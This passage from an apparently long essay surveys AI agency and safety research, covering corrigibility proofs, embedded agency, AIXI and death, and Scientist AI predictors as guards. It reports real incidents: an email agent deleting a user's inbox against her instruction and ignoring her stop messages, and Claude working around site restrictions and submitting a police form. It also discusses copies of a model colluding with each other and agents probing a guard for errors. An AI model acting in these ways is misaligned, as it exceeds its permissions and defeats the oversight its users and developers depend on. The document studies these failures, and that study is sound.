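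Soares and colleagues objected to penalties for deception because an agent with a reason to mislead people will look for ways to influence them that the definition of deception leaves out. The objection also applies to Nayebi's truthfulness term, which checks whether each statement is true and so would not penalise an agent that misleads people by choosing which true statements to make. The large weight on deference removes much of the reason to mislead in the one-step game, but only if the learned version of "waiting" matches what people mean by it.

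Nayebi also proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people implies the other. In the example with 60% confidence, deferring to a human who approves everything is worth −2, the same as acting at once, so the agent is perfectly corrigible but does harm on average. To guarantee that people do not lose on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human switches the agent off whenever the plan looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

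The paper extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. It also proves that no program can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. However, it is feasible to check whether an agent stays corrigible for a fixed number of steps.

### An agent that did not stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent running on her own Mac mini. Goldman (2026) reported in the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted her entire inbox, despite an instruction to ask for confirmation first. Yue had tried the same routine in a test inbox for weeks without trouble, and called the episode a "rookie mistake".

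Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, her real inbox was so large that the agent compacted its history to save space and lost the instruction. *The Horizon Gap* describes this kind of forgetting.

The screenshots show that at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. Yue told the agent to stop, but it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes there. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later acknowledged breaking her instruction and promised not to do it again, though this promise gives little assurance because the system had just lost an instruction.

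Nobody at PocketOS had time to step in. Yue had several minutes and knew exactly what was going wrong, but her messages did not stop the agent. A typed "stop" is one more observation in the agent's history, and the policy determines how the agent responds to it. Ending the process stops the agent whatever the policy is. Nothing in Yue's case suggests that the agent wanted to survive or valued its goal over her wishes. Her explanation accounts for the lost instruction but not for the failure of the later messages.

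The case also bears on how reliable human supervisors are. Yue had reason to trust the agent because it had worked well in a test inbox for weeks. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant Goldman interviewed, says most people either trust agents too much or check every output, whereas Nayebi's theorem assumes a vigilant human who does neither.

### Restrictions as obstacles

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. It sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching restricted data, and getting around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than incidents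 it had disclosed in July and September.

In most of the cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. A restriction is a correction made in advance, so an agent that works around one is choosing to act where it could have deferred, although this does not amount to resisting shutdown. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user overstepped less often. One explanation for the workarounds, based on the off-switch game, is that the models were too confident that people wanted the task finished. Training that rewards finished tasks could produce the same behaviour without any such belief.

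According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 once submitted a form telling a police department that it might have information about a homicide, leaving the name and contact fields blank. Switching the model off afterwards would not have withdrawn the tip.

Anthropic responded by changing the environment as well as the model. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outside websites during tests whatever the model's policy is, but an agent working for customers often needs the web.

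### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that undetected severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It rates catastrophic harm from a model with such misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The case for safety therefore depends more on the models not being dangerous than on people's ability to stop a dangerous one.

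Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

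The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. If they are right about why the risk was low, that risk will rise as models become more capable, unless methods for detecting and correcting misalignment also improve.

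## Agents that are part of the world they model

Summer Yue stopped her agent by ending its processes, and developers correct an AI model by retraining it. Most theories of agents cannot represent either event because they use the dualistic model, which puts the agent outside its environment. In that model, nothing that happens in the environment can alter the agent's policy or erase part of its history.

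The dualistic model therefore leaves out several things:

- Damage: a cosmic ray flips a bit in the agent's memory, and the agent acts on a history that never happened.
- Modification: a coding agent edits the file from which it loads its own instructions.
- Copies: an agent negotiates with another agent that runs the same model, so the reasoning that leads one to accept an offer probably leads the other to accept it too.
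- Prediction: in Newcomb's problem, somebody who predicts choices with 99% accuracy has put $1 million in a closed box only if they expect the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000.

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that is right 99% of the time puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the agent will also take an open box containing $1,000. Agents that take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and agents that take both get $11,000. Yet the contents are fixed before the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000. The two calculations conflict because the contents of the closed box depend on the agent's policy, while the usual theory assumes that they don't.

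### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, seeing only the screen and acting only through the controller, and he can hold every possible game in his head. AIXI is a good theory of agents like him. Emmy acts in the real world and is an embedded agent, meaning that she is physically part of the environment she models. She has no clean boundary between inputs and outputs, is smaller than her world, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same material as everything else.

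Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting difficulties into four overlapping subproblems. Decision theory concerns how Emmy can compare her options when her choice is another fact about the world. The problem of embedded world-models is that she cannot store even one complete description of a world that contains her. Robust delegation, which includes corrigibility, concerns how she can build a successor or improve herself without losing her goals. Subsystem alignment concerns her own parts. For example, if she sets up a process to make money for a project, that process may pursue money even when this harms the project.

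In the "five-and-ten problem", an agent's knowledge of its own program can lead it to make the wrong choice. The agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. Suppose it proves the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". It then takes the $5, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true because, in logic, any "if" statement with a false condition is true.

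A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this implication can also prove the statement. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

Using probabilities does not remove the problem. An agent that is certain to take the $5 cannot calculate what usually follows taking the $10 without dividing by zero. If it assigns a small probability to taking the $10, the calculation works but the answer may be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It keeps going left because it associates going right with being broken. Occasionally trying each action at random could correct this belief, but random exploration is dangerous where there are traps.

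### One predictor for actions and observations

The obvious repair is to predict the agent's actions along with the rest of its history. Solomonoff's predictor can do this because it can forecast any sequence of symbols. The agent then chooses the action with the best predicted outcome. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it fails, but nobody had proved it.

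After a history *h* and a possible action *a*, joint AIXI gives each program ν a weight proportional to

2^−K(ν) · ν(*h*, *a*),

where ν(*h*, *a*) is the probability that the program assigns to all the observations *and* all the actions so far. Ordinary AIXI counts only how well a program predicted the observations. Joint AIXI therefore keeps the factor that an intervention removes, and treats its own actions as evidence about the world.

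Wyeth and Hutter test it on an environment that returns each action as the next observation. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses include a short program for this environment. If that program is 10 bits long, its weight is 1/1,024, so AIXI gives the correct sequence of observations a probability of at least 1/1,024, whatever it does and however long it runs. This lower bound limits AIXI's total prediction error.

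For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that Joint AIXI gives to the correct observations falls to zero, and the agent never settles on the prediction that the next observation will match its action.

Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities that Solomonoff's predictor gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. The missing probability does not go to wrong observations. Wyeth and Hutter show that if joint AIXI rescales its forecasts to add up to 1, it learns any deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks its actions. Whether this also works in environments with chance events is an open problem.

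The failure might never happen to an agent that chooses its own actions. The proof uses adversarially chosen harmful sequences that no program can generate. Joint AIXI is itself incomputable, so the proof cannot rule out that it would produce such a sequence, but Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it ever would.

### Agents that predict one another

Joint AIXI considers only computable sources, so none of its hypotheses describes its own behaviour exactly. Adding the missing hypothesis is difficult. Suppose two agents each keep a list of policies that the other might follow. If agent 1's real policy is missing from agent 2's list, agent 2 can add it. But this changes agent 2's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from agent 1's list.

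Meulemans and colleagues avoid this circularity with a framework called embedded universal predictive intelligence. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which combines a policy for the agent with an environment. The agent updates its beliefs about universes after each of its own actions and each observation. It forecasts with a predictor that the programs among its hypotheses can also query. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists. Their construction is an alternative to the earlier reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that use the same oracle and randomises some answers to avoid contradictions.

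The main result assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent gives the true universe a positive probability. Under this assumption, the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities of its own actions and of the actions of other agents that are forecasting it.

An agent's beliefs about itself and about other agents can also support each other. If two agents have identical programs of 1,000 bits, a description of both needs little more than 1,000 bits, while two unrelated programs of the same length need about 2,000. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore favours worlds that contain similar agents. In such a world, the agent can use what it knows about itself to predict the others.

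### When copies cooperate

This changes what happens in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the agent thinks that its opponent is an exact copy with probability *c*, and otherwise somebody whose choice has nothing to do with its own. Against the unrelated opponent, defecting always earns 1 more. Against the copy, cooperating earns 1 more, because the copy does the same. The expected advantage of cooperating is therefore

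*c* × 1 − (1 − *c*) × 1 = 2*c* − 1,

which is positive when *c* is above ½.

Meulemans and colleagues work out what happens when two identical agents play repeatedly, do not know that they are identical, and care only about the current round. Let α be the initial probability of a copy, and let *m* be the probability that a policy drawn from the agent's prior would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defections,

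*c* = α ÷ (α + (1 − α)*m*).

Suppose α is 0.1, 5% of the prior belongs to policies that always defect, and each round rules out half of the others that remain. After three rounds *m* is 0.17 and *c* is 0.40, so the agents still defect. After four rounds *m* is 0.11 and *c* is just over 0.50, so they cooperate from then on. But *m* never falls below 0.05, however many times both agents defect, so if the prior sets α below about 0.048, they never cooperate.

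It also depends on evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence. Causal decision theory instead treats the choice as an intervention, do(*a*), so an agent that follows it defects even against a known copy of itself, because its choice does not cause the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential version because it makes cooperation possible and because current models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities.

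A copy of the agent does choose as the agent chooses, so the connection here is real. In the similar prize-or-frog problem, inferring a connection was a mistake because the location of the prize had nothing to do with the model's guess. With a grain of truth, the agent can learn which case it is in from the results of the actions it takes, but this is not guaranteed for actions it never tries.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents have to learn about their rewards from experience, *any* set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium for some set of beliefs that experience never contradicts. For example, an agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would lead to disaster, as AIXI does with a dogmatic prior. The theory is compatible with almost any behaviour unless agents' beliefs are restricted or the agents explore.

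The framework also leaves out much of Emmy's situation. Its agents are incomputable, and they can predict one another only because they all consult the same predictor. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how an agent could safely modify its own goals or decision procedure. In the main version, the agent plans as if it will choose all its later actions itself, even if it forecasts that somebody is about to reprogram it. In another version, the agent plans only its next step and relies on its forecast of its own behaviour after that.

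Cooperation between copies of a model can be undesirable. If a company uses one copy to check another's work, it needs the checker not to favor the other copy.

### Death as missing probability

Death is a good test of these theories because it is something that happens to the agent itself. AIXI's definition never mentions it, but the mathematics has a place for it. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that stop producing observations, and no algorithm can weed them all out. Its probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1, as joint AIXI's can. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as a chance of death, after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing:

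P(death | *h*, do(*a*)) = 1 − Σₒ ν(*o* | *h*, do(*a*)).

The agent's value adds up rewards only over observations that arrive, so the possibility that none arrives contributes 0. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent treats death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, even though no one set the reward for death to 0.

Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change how policies rank, because it shifts every policy's value by the same amount. If the agent can die, the constant can change the ranking, because it applies only to the steps the agent survives.

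Suppose an agent can work carefully for a reward of 0.8 per step, or recklessly for 0.6 with a 10% chance of dying before each reward. It can also take an action that kills it at once. Let γ be 0.9, and scale values so that a steady reward of 0.8 is worth 0.8. The reckless policy is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.28. Subtracting 1 from every reward moves the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0].

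| Policy | Rewards in [0, 1], death worth 0 | Rewards in [−1, 0], death worth 0 | Rewards in [−1, 0], death worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Reckless | 0.28 | −0.19 | −0.72 |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Shifting the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] reverses the ranking, so death goes from the worst possible outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues prove in general that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. Assigning death an explicit value and shifting it along with the rewards prevents this reversal, as the last column shows.

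Martin and colleagues suggest that the reward range could serve as a tripwire, making an agent end itself once it becomes intelligent enough to threaten people. The proof does not cover what else the agent might do before then. Like the robot that misbehaves to get its shutdown button pressed, it could do harm if that were the quickest way to end itself.

An agent that has to learn about its environment can collect evidence only while it is alive, so it can come to underestimate the risk of death. Suppose every step carries a 10% chance of death, but the agent starts out giving equal probability to that hypothesis and to the hypothesis that there is no danger. Each step it survives favours the safe hypothesis. After 10 steps it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 0.9¹⁰ ÷ (1 + 0.9¹⁰) = 0.26, which falls to 0.005 after 50 steps. The risk is still 10% per step, and only about one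 such agent in 200 survives 50 steps.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying from the actions it actually takes falls towards zero, whatever the real risk. It may still consider other actions deadly.

### Value under ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) that missing probability may mean only that some hypotheses have stopped making predictions, not that the agent has died. On this reading, the agent is ignorant of what comes next, and its beliefs are a set of probability distributions, one for each way of allocating the missing probability.

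An agent can get a single value by assuming the worst distribution in the set. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst that can follow is a reward of 0 forever, so this agent gets the same value as the usual formula. Otherwise, the two interpretations can lead to different choices.

In their example, one action always pays 1. The other pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of ½ that the environment's predictions end before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* is weighted by 2^−*t*, so always taking the first action is worth 1. If the missing probability is read as the chance of death, always taking the second is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + …) = ⅔, and the agent chooses the first. If it is read as ignorance, and the lowest reward in this environment is 1, the agent expects at least 1 at every step after the predictions end. Always taking the second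 action is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

The worst-case reading also removes the odd effect of shifting rewards. When the reward range shifts to [−1, 0], the worst outcome shifts to −1 too, which gives the last column of the table above.

Wyeth and Hutter let designers assign a utility to any history, including one that stops, so a history that stops need not default to 0. The utility function must be continuous, which roughly means that events far in the future make little difference. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step *t* gives a utility of 1 − 1/*t*, waiting one more step is always better.

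They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death, and they do not think that ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst. Designers therefore have to specify an agent's attitude to its own death, like any other part of its goal.

### Is the outside view close enough?

An engineer might object that none of this matters yet. While a language model agent runs, its parameters usually stay unchanged on a server it cannot reach, and all its actions and observations pass through a narrow text channel. Its situation is close to that of Alexei with his controller. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are independent, their embedded agent behaves exactly like an outside one. An outside agent can also learn to cooperate with its copy if it starts with a strong enough belief that the environment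 imitates its actions, which is false but leads to the same choices.

The reply works well for a single agent on a short task. It can also work when the agent's memory changes in some ways, if theorists move the boundary between agent and environment. Yue's agent lost an instruction when it compacted its history, so it no longer had the complete record that the theory assumes. But theorists can treat the stored history as part of the environment and the summary as an observation. The agent then sees only part of its environment's state, which existing theory can handle.

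Moving the boundary between agent and environment helps less when the agent can change what remains on its own side. An agent with access to its own program or parameters can alter the policy that the theory treats as fixed. OpenClaw, for example, ran on the same computer it acted on, so it could in principle have damaged the program that ran it.

Copies of an agent are a problem even if no agent can modify its own program. Regret compares an agent's policy with a better one in the same environment, which here includes the other copy. Suppose a developer releases a model that always defects, and two copies meet in the prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 and has no regret, because cooperating against a defector would have earned it 0. But the developer chose the policy for both copies, and if the model had cooperated with its copies, each would have earned 2. Any calculation that holds the other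 copy's policy fixed does not count this loss.

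## Whether an AI that only predicts avoids these problems

Most of the problems described so far arise because an AI system acts. Developers could build systems, often called oracles, that only answer questions and leave every action to people. An oracle would not delete databases, and shutting it down would not interrupt a plan, provided that training had not given it hidden goals.

### Scientist AI

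The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that explains and predicts what it observes without pursuing goals. It would help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*).

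Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the current formal version, which has three stages:

1. Contextualization labels the training data. Measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, such as "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward".
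2. The Predictor learns to estimate the probability of one statement given another. A second component, the Explainer, suggests hypotheses that bear on the question. If the data records that somebody made a claim, one of the hypotheses must be that the claim is true.
3. The Scaffold, a program that people can read and audit, decides which answers to release.

The Scaffold can also use the Predictor as a guard on an agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the probability P of a specified harm with and without the patch, and the Scaffold blocks the patch if installing it would raise the log-odds of that harm, ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), by more than a threshold α.

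If the patch raises the probability of an outage from 0.001 to 0.004, the log-odds rise by 1.39, so a threshold of 1 blocks it. An action that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.20 increases the log-odds by only 0.81 and passes, although it adds much more risk. Where harm is already likely, designers would need a lower threshold or a separate cap on the total probability.

LawZero has so far published mostly theory, along with experiments on whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other AI systems.

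### The argument for a safe predictor

Bengio and colleagues argue first that the Predictor will be accurate and then that it will be safe. Their argument has seven premises:

1. Labelling turns unreliable text into reliable data, because "this source said X" can be true when X is false.
2. Hypotheses about the world explain these records better than imitation does, since one fact can account for what many people say.
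3. With enough computation, the Predictor's answers approach the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset.
4. Confident answers that the posterior does not support become very rare.
5. The harms in question require many coordinated wrong answers, or extremely large errors.
6. Before training, predictors that would give such answers are rare at every level of training loss.
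7. Training does not favour them, because it never rewards an answer for its effects on the world.

The safety premises lead to a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured C or R for a real system.

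### Testing the premises

There is good reason to require labelling, but there is still no algorithm for doing it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites Anthropic's finding that models trained on text about undesirable behaviour become more likely to reproduce it. A predictor that treats such text as evidence about its writers should be less likely to copy them.

The claim that facts explain the records better than imitation does is weakest where nobody has measured the facts. If almost every writer believes X, then "X is true" and "people generally believe X" predict much the same text. Questions about the dangers of a new technology are often like this. Bengio and colleagues treat the claim as an assumption that needs testing, for instance by asking the Predictor about a statement in both its factual and reported forms.

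Even if the Predictor becomes accurate, the guarantee covers only the questions it usually receives. Like the guarantees for passive prediction, it allows errors on rare questions, and an agent may seek out those errors. If a guard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly approving each harmful plan, independently each time, an agent that submits 10,000 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions from their safety argument.

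They also leave out unintentional, uncoordinated mistakes. This is reasonable for a theorem about hidden goals, but a guard must also catch single errors, since PocketOS lost its database because of one request.

The rarity of dangerous predictors is, by itself, only weak evidence that training won't produce one. Networks that play good chess are also extremely rare before training, yet training finds them because it rewards good play. The safety case therefore depends mainly on not rewarding the predictor for steering the world. Training could still favour a dangerous predictor by accident, for example if a network that plans is a compact way of forecasting people who plan. Bengio and colleagues include this possibility in C and argue that it is small.

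### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues call training consequence-invariant if it treats futures symmetrically. More exactly, if a relabelling of future events leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, then applying it to both the old and the updated predictor must not change the probability of the training update between them.

In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line. Its probability of moving right equals the announced forecast, as long as that forecast is between ¼ and ¾. Any forecast in that range becomes correct once announced, so a predictor could steer the marker to position 10 by announcing ¾ when the marker is below 10 and ¼ when it is above.

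Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged in this world. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

Q(right | position *z*) = 1 − Q(right | position −*z*).

Steering towards 10 breaks this rule because it requires a forecast of ¾ at both 5 and −5, whereas the rule requires ¼ at −5 if the forecast at 5 is ¾. Steering towards 0 is compatible with the rule, because it requires ¼ at 5 and ¾ at −5. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the world has. It also applies directly only to a predictor that has the symmetry. The design requires the training process to have the symmetry, so a partly trained predictor can still make asymmetric errors.

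### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An honest predictor still affects the world when people act on its answers. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an app that predicts a route will be fastest, so drivers choose it and it fills with traffic. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

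Let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes *z* when people use a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the model's loss. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals:

- A performatively optimal model minimises E[ℓ(*z*; θ)] with *z* drawn from D(θ), so changing the model also changes the outcomes.
- A performatively stable model θ* minimises E[ℓ(*z*; θ)] with *z* drawn from D(θ*), so the outcomes stay fixed while the alternatives compete.

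A stable model gives its developers no reason to retrain, because it already fits the data that its own use produces.

Suppose a newspaper announces a probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run. After depositors read the forecast, the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The forecast is self-consistent if it matches the probability it brings about, which means *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The only solution is *p* = 0.5.

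If the newspaper first announces a 0.1 probability of a run, the true probability is 0.18. If it then announces 0.18, the true probability becomes 0.244. Each update honestly corrects the last forecast but also makes a run more likely. Each one closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.5, so after ten updates the forecast is about 0.46.

### What an accuracy score rewards

Suppose the newspaper scores forecasts by their squared error, where the outcome is 1 for a run and 0 for no run. The expected error is 0.1 + 0.6*p* − 0.6*p*².

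| Announced probability | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The only self-consistent forecast gets the worst score, because it leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable point can also be the worst one in other settings. In this example, the best forecasts are 0 and 1, which are both slightly wrong but make the outcome easier to predict. If the true probability were 0.12 + 0.8*p*, announcing that a run is certain would have an error of 0.08, against 0.12 for announcing that no run will happen. A system that maximised accuracy would then cause a run with probability 0.92.

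Whether a real system learns to do this depends on how its developers train and select it. Training on a fixed set of past records does not reward a forecast for its influence. But if developers publish forecasts from several versions of a model and keep the version whose forecasts are most accurate, they favour versions that make outcomes predictable, even if no version plans to. Scientist AI's design rules out this kind of selection.

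A different scoring rule helps only partly. Under the logarithmic score, the kind used to train language models, the best-scoring announcements in the bank example are about 0.04 and 0.96, but making them leads to true probabilities of 0.13 and 0.87. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. If a forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed rule for yes-or-no questions can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one, but no rule can do this in general for questions with more than two outcomes.

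### Choosing among honest forecasts

Sometimes several forecasts are self-consistent. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank example, depositors respond differently, and the honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeatedly correcting the forecast leads to 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and to 0.9 if it starts above 0.6. The newspaper could therefore be honest and still decide whether a run is unlikely or very likely.

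Scientist AI treats the release of a forecast as an intervention. A released forecast *q* for an event *y* should satisfy

*q* = Q(*y* | do(release *q*)).

If several values satisfy this, the Scaffold chooses among them using criteria that people have written down and can audit. The choice openly depends on which outcome is better, so the program around the Predictor has some of the goal-directedness that the Predictor lacks. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests that a guard could instead use a range of probabilities, compare the highest probability of harm with its threshold, and then approve the action, block it or refer it to someone else.

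There may also be no self-consistent forecast. Suppose a regulator rescues the bank whenever the forecast is above 0.5, which cuts the probability of a run from 0.8 to 0.2. If the forecast is 0.8, the regulator steps in and the probability falls to 0.2, but if the forecast is 0.2, the regulator does nothing and the probability stays at 0.8. Every possible forecast is wrong by at least 0.3. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice, because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. A guard on an agent also acts when a prediction crosses a threshold.

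### Scoring forecasts that nobody read

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed scoring an oracle only on forecasts that nobody reads, to remove its incentive to influence outcomes. After the oracle makes a forecast, a random draw determines whether people see it. If it stays hidden, the developers later score it against what happened.

Suppose a bank run has probability 0.15 when the newspaper publishes nothing. The best sealed forecast is then 0.15, and the oracle gains nothing by exaggerating. But if depositors read that forecast, the probability of a run rises to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.22, so the forecast is accurate only if they don't see it.

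This is acceptable for some warnings. If an oracle forecasts that a dam will fail, engineers can repair it, and it does no harm that the forecast then proves wrong. But they cannot learn from the forecast whether the repair will be enough. Hiding forecasts also has drawbacks. An oracle that hides one answer in 100 needs about 100 questions for each scored example, and the hidden answer may be one that somebody urgently needed.

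In the 2025 version of Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues suggest a related safeguard, which is to ask the system for predictions about an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect on anything else. This removes self-fulfilling forecasts but leaves the same gap between the imagined world and the real one.

### Advice needs forecasts of interventions

People who ask an oracle for advice want to know what their actions will change, but a forecast based on past records can mislead them. Suppose 20% of banks are in trouble, but the records do not show which. Half of the troubled banks and 5% of the sound ones limit withdrawals. Limiting withdrawals cuts a troubled bank's chance of collapse from 60% to 30%, and sound banks never collapse.

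In the records, the probability of collapse is 0.03 ÷ 0.14 = 0.21 for banks with limits and 0.06 ÷ 0.86 = 0.07 for banks without them. An oracle that reported these figures accurately would seem to advise against limits. But if somebody sets the policy without knowing which banks are in trouble, the probabilities are

P(collapse | do(limits)) = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

P(collapse | do(no limits)) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

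Limiting an AI to prediction removes only part of the danger. A predictor that guards against harmful actions still has to forecast what a proposed action would cause, rather than what usually accompanies it. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Predictor to answer questions about interventions. They suggest training it on sampled causal models and on small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes. Testing is needed to show whether this is enough for questions about banks or software.

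### How predictors become agents

A short program can turn a predictor that accurately estimates the effects of actions into an agent. The program queries the predictor for P(success | do(*a*)) for every available action *a*, carries out the action with the highest probability, and repeats. Similarly, a program that only rates chess moves becomes a player once someone adds code that plays its top-rated move.

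In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the ways a system can affect the world. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting goal-directedness and affordances. The short program adds both back without changing the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around a non-agentic Predictor may be an agent.

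The economic argument is that people will build agents because human action is slow and expensive. Suppose a software job takes 200 commands, and a person needs five minutes to read and run each one. The person spends nearly 17 hours on a job that an agent might finish in minutes. If 1% of the agent's commands are wrong, a company may prefer repairing two mistakes to paying for those hours, unless a mistake is as serious as deleting its database. A company that accepts this risk can also charge less than competitors that don't.

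Developers already turn language models, which start out as text predictors, into agents. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) describes "agentic training", in which models learn by trial and error to complete tasks with software tools and people. PocketOS's coding agent and Summer Yue's email agent, both from 2026, ran commands without waiting for a person to approve each one. These examples don't establish what share of AI use is now agentic.

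LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that LawZero is also researching agentic extensions, but that the present safety case does not cover larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. Such systems could still be safer than ordinary agents, because their goals would be in code that people can inspect and an honest Predictor would estimate the harm from each action. But another system must respond sensibly to those estimates. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a test of a different guardrail in which an agent took a risk score of zero as confirmation of its plan and went ahead.

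### Limiting how long an agent may act alone

A system between an oracle and an unrestricted agent could take a limited number of actions before having to consult a person. Osogami (2025) proposes regulating agents in this way, by the number of actions they take in a row. Existing rules often use the amount of computation used in training instead. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami argues that this misses agents that gain much of their ability by reasoning at length while they run. That later computation is hard to count because agents can share it, store its results or learn from it.

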